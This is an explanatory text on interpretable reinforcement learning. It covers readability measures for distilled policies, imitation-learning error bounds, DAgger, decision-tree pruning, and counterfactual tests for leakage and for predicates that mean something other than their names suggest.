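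People also make systematic mistakes when they read Boolean descriptions. One experiment used the description "It's red and it's square, or else it's red". "Or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. Both parts are true of a red square, so the description fits only red objects that aren't square. Most participants thought that a red square would fit too. People did well on similar descriptions that don't lead to this mistake. Anyone who writes out an agent's rules in words should therefore avoid "or else" and say whether both parts may be true.

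User studies mostly support the use of trees. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies found decision trees easier to understand than models that involve equations, such as weighted sums and neural networks. People also rated models of the same kind differently depending on their size. But these findings may not carry over to other users and tasks, and a very deep tree can be harder to read than a small network.

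The most direct check is to give people the formula and a set of states, and ask what the agent will do in each. Their accuracy and speed show whether they can follow the formula. The toy agent's "turn left" formula is true in only 4 of 12 states, so a person who always answers "no" gets 67% right without reading it. A better test has equal numbers of states where the formula is true and where it is false, and includes states where a likely misreading gives the wrong answer. If several readers make the same mistake in the same states, the wording is probably at fault. If their mistakes are scattered and increase with the number of conjunctions, the formula is probably too long.

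### Measuring readability without readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues propose two substitutes that a computer can measure. The time a policy takes to choose one action stands in for the effort of working out a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. The two can differ a lot. For example, a balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests, but any one decision uses only six of them.

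Both measures depend on how the policy is programmed. A neural network can look fast because it uses optimised matrix operations that no reader could carry out in her head. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy first, rewriting it as a plain Python program with every comparison and multiplication written out. Without this step, policies of the same kind scored almost the same even when one had many more parameters than another.

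They applied the method to about 40,000 policies of 15 kinds, all trained to imitate neural networks. Measured by time per action, trees were more readable than networks, which agrees with the user studies. Measured by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No kind of policy offered the best balance of readability and return on every task. A tree offered the best balance in Pong, and a small network did in LunarLander. None of the policies reached the score that counted as solving the Atari game Seaquest, where the state consists of 180 numbers.

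These measures help compare many policies quickly, but they ignore what the inputs mean. Renaming the predicate "lava_ahead" to "x3" throughout a program would leave its running time unchanged and reduce its size in bytes, so the program would score as slightly more readable. A formula over pixels could also score well. The measures make sense for comparing formulas over the same predicates, once people have checked that they understand those predicates.

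### How small errors add up over an episode

The second check is whether the condition predicts what the agent does. Each rule needs its own accuracy figure, because an overall figure can mask a weak rule, such as the wall rule in McCarthy and colleagues' lava grids, which was right only 58% of the time. Even if every rule predicts the agent's actions accurately, the rules may not work when used to choose actions.

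Observers usually measure fidelity in states the agent visited. Suppose the toy agent always turns left at a certain junction, so the recordings contain nothing from the corridor straight ahead. If an agent following the rules goes straight there just once, it enters a corridor missing from the examples. The rules may then be wrong at every step, although they were right in 99% of the recorded states.

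Imitation learning, the study of how to copy another agent's behaviour, has a standard bound for this. Suppose that an episode has T steps, that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that the rules disagree with the agent in a share ε of the steps in the agent's own episodes. Until the first disagreement, the rules visit the same states as the agent. The chance that a disagreement occurs at all is at most Tε, and it can cost at most the whole return of T. Therefore

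$$J_{\text{agent}} - J_{\text{rules}} \le T^2 \varepsilon$$

where J is the expected return. Doubling the length of the episode multiplies the bound by four. (The factor 1/(1 − γ)² in Garrido-Merchán's first bound has the same origin, with 1/(1 − γ) in the role of T.)

The next table compares the bound with two invented worlds. In the first, each step has the same independent chance of a mistake, and the first mistake ends all further reward, as stepping into lava would. In the second, the agent can recover, but it loses three steps' worth of reward for each mistake.

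| Disagreement per step | Steps | Bound | Loss if the first mistake is fatal | Loss if each mistake costs three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 3 |
| 1% | 200 | 400 | 114.3 | 6 |

With 1% disagreement, the bound is useless because a 100-step episode can't lose more than 100, but losses in the first world are still large. At 0.1%, making the episode twice as long almost quadruples losses in the first world but only doubles them in the second.

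The loss per mistake is therefore as important as the number of mistakes. If a mistake costs at most u when the agent takes over again immediately afterwards, the loss is at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

where ε′ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the rules themselves reach. This bound grows only in proportion to T, but recordings of the agent's own episodes provide no estimate of ε′.

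### Collecting labels where the rules go

DAgger supplies the missing data. In the junction example, it would follow the rules into the unfamiliar corridor and record what the agent's network would do there. Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger produced better policies than behaviour cloning, which uses only the agent's own episodes, on both simple control tasks and simulated robots. On the robots, the copies still typically performed far worse than the original agents, so better data can't make up for a policy class that is too simple.

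A variant called Q-DAgger also takes the cost of mistakes into account. It gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the agent's usual value in that state and the value of its worst action. Suppose the value is 0.9 in two states. In an open room, the worst action wastes a step and is worth 0.85, so the weight is 0.05. In front of lava, the worst action is worth −1, and the weight is 1.9. A mistake in front of lava then counts as much as 38 mistakes in the open room.

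An observer should measure how often the rules agree with the agent, both in the agent's own episodes and in episodes where the rules choose the actions, and also record the return. If agreement is high in the first case and much lower in the second, the rules are leading to unfamiliar states, and more labels from those states may help. If they don't, the predicates may be unable to express what the agent does there. If agreement is high in both cases but the return is low, as may have happened with the nine rules for CartPole, the few remaining disagreements are enough to lower the return.

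### How far one can prune a tree

Shorter rules are easier to read but more likely to leave out something important. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) studies this trade-off by pruning trees that imitate trained networks and running the smaller trees in the environment. Before pruning, each tree has up to 1,024 leaves.

When two neighbouring leaves have the same action, the algorithm replaces them and the test above them with a single leaf, which never changes the tree's behaviour. Further pruning does change its behaviour. Ringer and Tokic's main method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the new tree and keeps the change only if the average return has not dropped too far since the previous step and stays above a fixed minimum. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half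 and tries each half separately.

The test is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial for the return. A tree for the toy agent might reach the node that checks for lava in only 1% of steps, but the agent would die without it. Based on visit counts alone, that node would seem a good candidate for removal.

The table shows some of the steps for a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, where a return of 200 counts as solving the task. The original network's return was about 262.

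| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ± 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves has 3% of the original tree's leaves and kept 87% of its return. It also had a higher return than the tree with 116 leaves, so return does not always fall as the tree gets smaller. Ringer and Tokic suggest that removing branches that fit chance patterns can sometimes improve a policy.

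Some of the differences may be due to chance. If each average comes from 100 episodes and the spread is a standard deviation, the averages are uncertain by about 9 to 16 points. Picking the best result from many pruning steps also tends to favor lucky results. Kohler and colleagues address this by running the chosen policies again on 100 new episodes, which would make sense here too.

Pruning can't help if the first tree is poor. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned 1,815, compared with the network's 3,917. Even 32 leaves are a lot to read, and Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understood the pruned trees. They point out that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one. Their method accepts changes based on return, so the pruned tree may be a good policy but a worse description of the network, as with Garrido-Merchán's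 edited programs.

Average return can also hide a rare disaster, so an observer can search directly for a forbidden combination of state and action. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether the lander is ever close to the ground while the policy pushes it downwards. A solver either finds such a state or proves that none exists. For a Boolean condition over 11 predicates, a computer can try all 2,048 combinations and list those in which L is true and the rules output "forward". An empty list proves that the rules never output "forward" when L is true. It doesn't prove that the agent never walks into lava, because L may be wrong.

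### Whether a predicate means what its name suggests

When a network supplies the predicates, their names describe what the designer wanted it to detect, but the network may have learned to detect something else that usually occurs with it. If lava is orange on every training map and hardly anything else is, a network that detects orange in the cell ahead will identify lava almost perfectly. Testing on new images from the same maps can't reveal the problem, because lava and orange still occur together.

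The remedy is to change one property of a scene at a time and see whether the predicate responds as it should. In a simulator this is easy, since one can redraw the same state with a single difference. For "lava ahead", the tests could look like this:

| Change to the scene | Correct response | If the response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the lava ahead with floor | L changes from 1 to 0 | L depends on the surroundings |
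| Make the lava ahead grey | L stays 1 | L depends on colour |
| Put an orange carpet on a clear cell ahead | L stays 0 | L depends on colour |
| Move the lava from the cell ahead to the next one | L changes from 1 to 0 | L ignores the exact position |
| Take away the agent's key | L stays the same | L carries information about the key |

The tester should try each change in many scenes and report the share in which the response was correct, because a predictor may pass in one room and fail in another. The changes must also produce scenes that could occur. If someone removes the lava but leaves its glow on the walls, the predictor may answer wrongly only because the picture is strange.

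An accurate predictor can also pass on more information than its name suggests, as the graded scores may have done for Raman and colleagues' Pong agents. Researchers call this leakage, and it is a particular risk if training for reward also changes the predictor. For example, suppose that when there is lava ahead, the score for "lava ahead" is 0.95 if the goal is on the left and 0.85 if it is on the right. Both scores round to 1, so the predictor looks perfect. But the part of the agent that chooses actions can choose left when the score is above 0.9 and right when it is below. A reader who sees only the predicate's name would think that the agent's choice of direction does not depend on where the goal is.

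Rounding does not always stop leakage. The toy agent's L and W are never both true, so a network could output L = 1 and W = 1 to encode some third situation. Counting the impossible combinations in the network's output would reveal this.

Three other tests can detect leakage:

- **Replace the scores with true yes/no values.** If the agent's return falls, the agent relied on something besides the named facts. It may need extra information in the scores, or it may have adapted to the predictor's mistakes.
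- **Compare states with identical true values.** Take states where L, W, F and K are the same but the goal is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half. Train a simple classifier to guess the side from the predictor's scores. If no information leaks, it should be right about 50% of the time on new states. If it is right 80% of the time, the scores contain information about the goal.
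- **Correct individual mistakes.** Setting a wrong predicate to its true value should usually help. If it often makes the agent's choice worse, the agent has learned to use the predicate in a way that doesn't match its name.

The second test finds information that is available to the agent, whether or not the agent uses it, so the first test is a better guide to whether a formula over rounded predicates can replace the original policy. The first test is also easy to run when the simulator can supply the true values.

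### When two conditions fit the same data

Even with perfect predicates, the data may not determine the formula. Suppose the toy agent gets a fifth predicate, O, which is true if the cell ahead is orange. On the training maps, all lava is orange and nothing else is, so L and O always agree. Then these two conditions for "turn left" are equally accurate and equally long:

- (L AND F) OR (W AND F)
- (O AND F) OR (W AND F)

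They give different results only on a map where some lava isn't orange or where something other than lava is orange. In every row of the table, the cell to the left is free.

| Cell ahead | On the training maps? | Condition with L | Condition with O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange lava | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Wall | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Clear floor | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Grey lava | No | 1 | 0 |
| Orange carpet | No | 0 | 1 |

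An agent using the second condition fails to avoid grey lava and avoids a harmless carpet. More examples from the training maps would not help, just as no state in the toy grid could be used to eliminate the leftover term L AND W. The opponent's paddle, which the SCoBot followed in Pong, was a real counterpart to O.

A learner biased toward short formulas hides this problem because it keeps only one of L and O, and which one may depend on the order of the predicates in a file. Elimination keeps both. For "moving forward is safe", its result contains NOT L AND NOT W AND NOT O, so the agent stops in front of both grey lava and the orange carpet. This formula is longer but more cautious, and the reader can see from it that the data never separated L from O.

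A sample can easily miss a very rare difference between the two predicates. If L and O differ in one state in a thousand, a random sample of 500 states has a 61% chance of containing no such state, and a sample needs about 3,000 states to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Samples made of whole recorded episodes need more states, since the states within an episode are not independent.

The simplest way to look for alternatives is to compare every pair of predicates and list those that always or almost always agree, or always disagree. With 40 predicates, there are only 780 pairs. Pairwise comparison misses cases where one predicate matches a combination of others, so it also helps to remove each predicate in turn and learn the condition again. If the accuracy doesn't change when L is missing, the data do not show that the condition has to mention lava. A third check is to learn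 the condition from different random halves of the episodes and see whether the same predicates keep appearing.

When two candidate conditions remain, the next step is to find or build a state where they differ. If the condition describes a trained agent, the observer can show the agent grey lava and an orange carpet and record what it does. If the agent turns away from the lava and ignores the carpet, the condition with L is the better description. If it turns away from both, the right description may be (L AND F) OR (O AND F) OR (W AND F), which also fits the original data. If the condition is meant to control the agent, the designer can label the new states or add them to the training maps. If nobody can create such states, the reader should get both formulas and a list of the situations where they differ, so that she can decide which of those situations to allow before the agent meets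 one.
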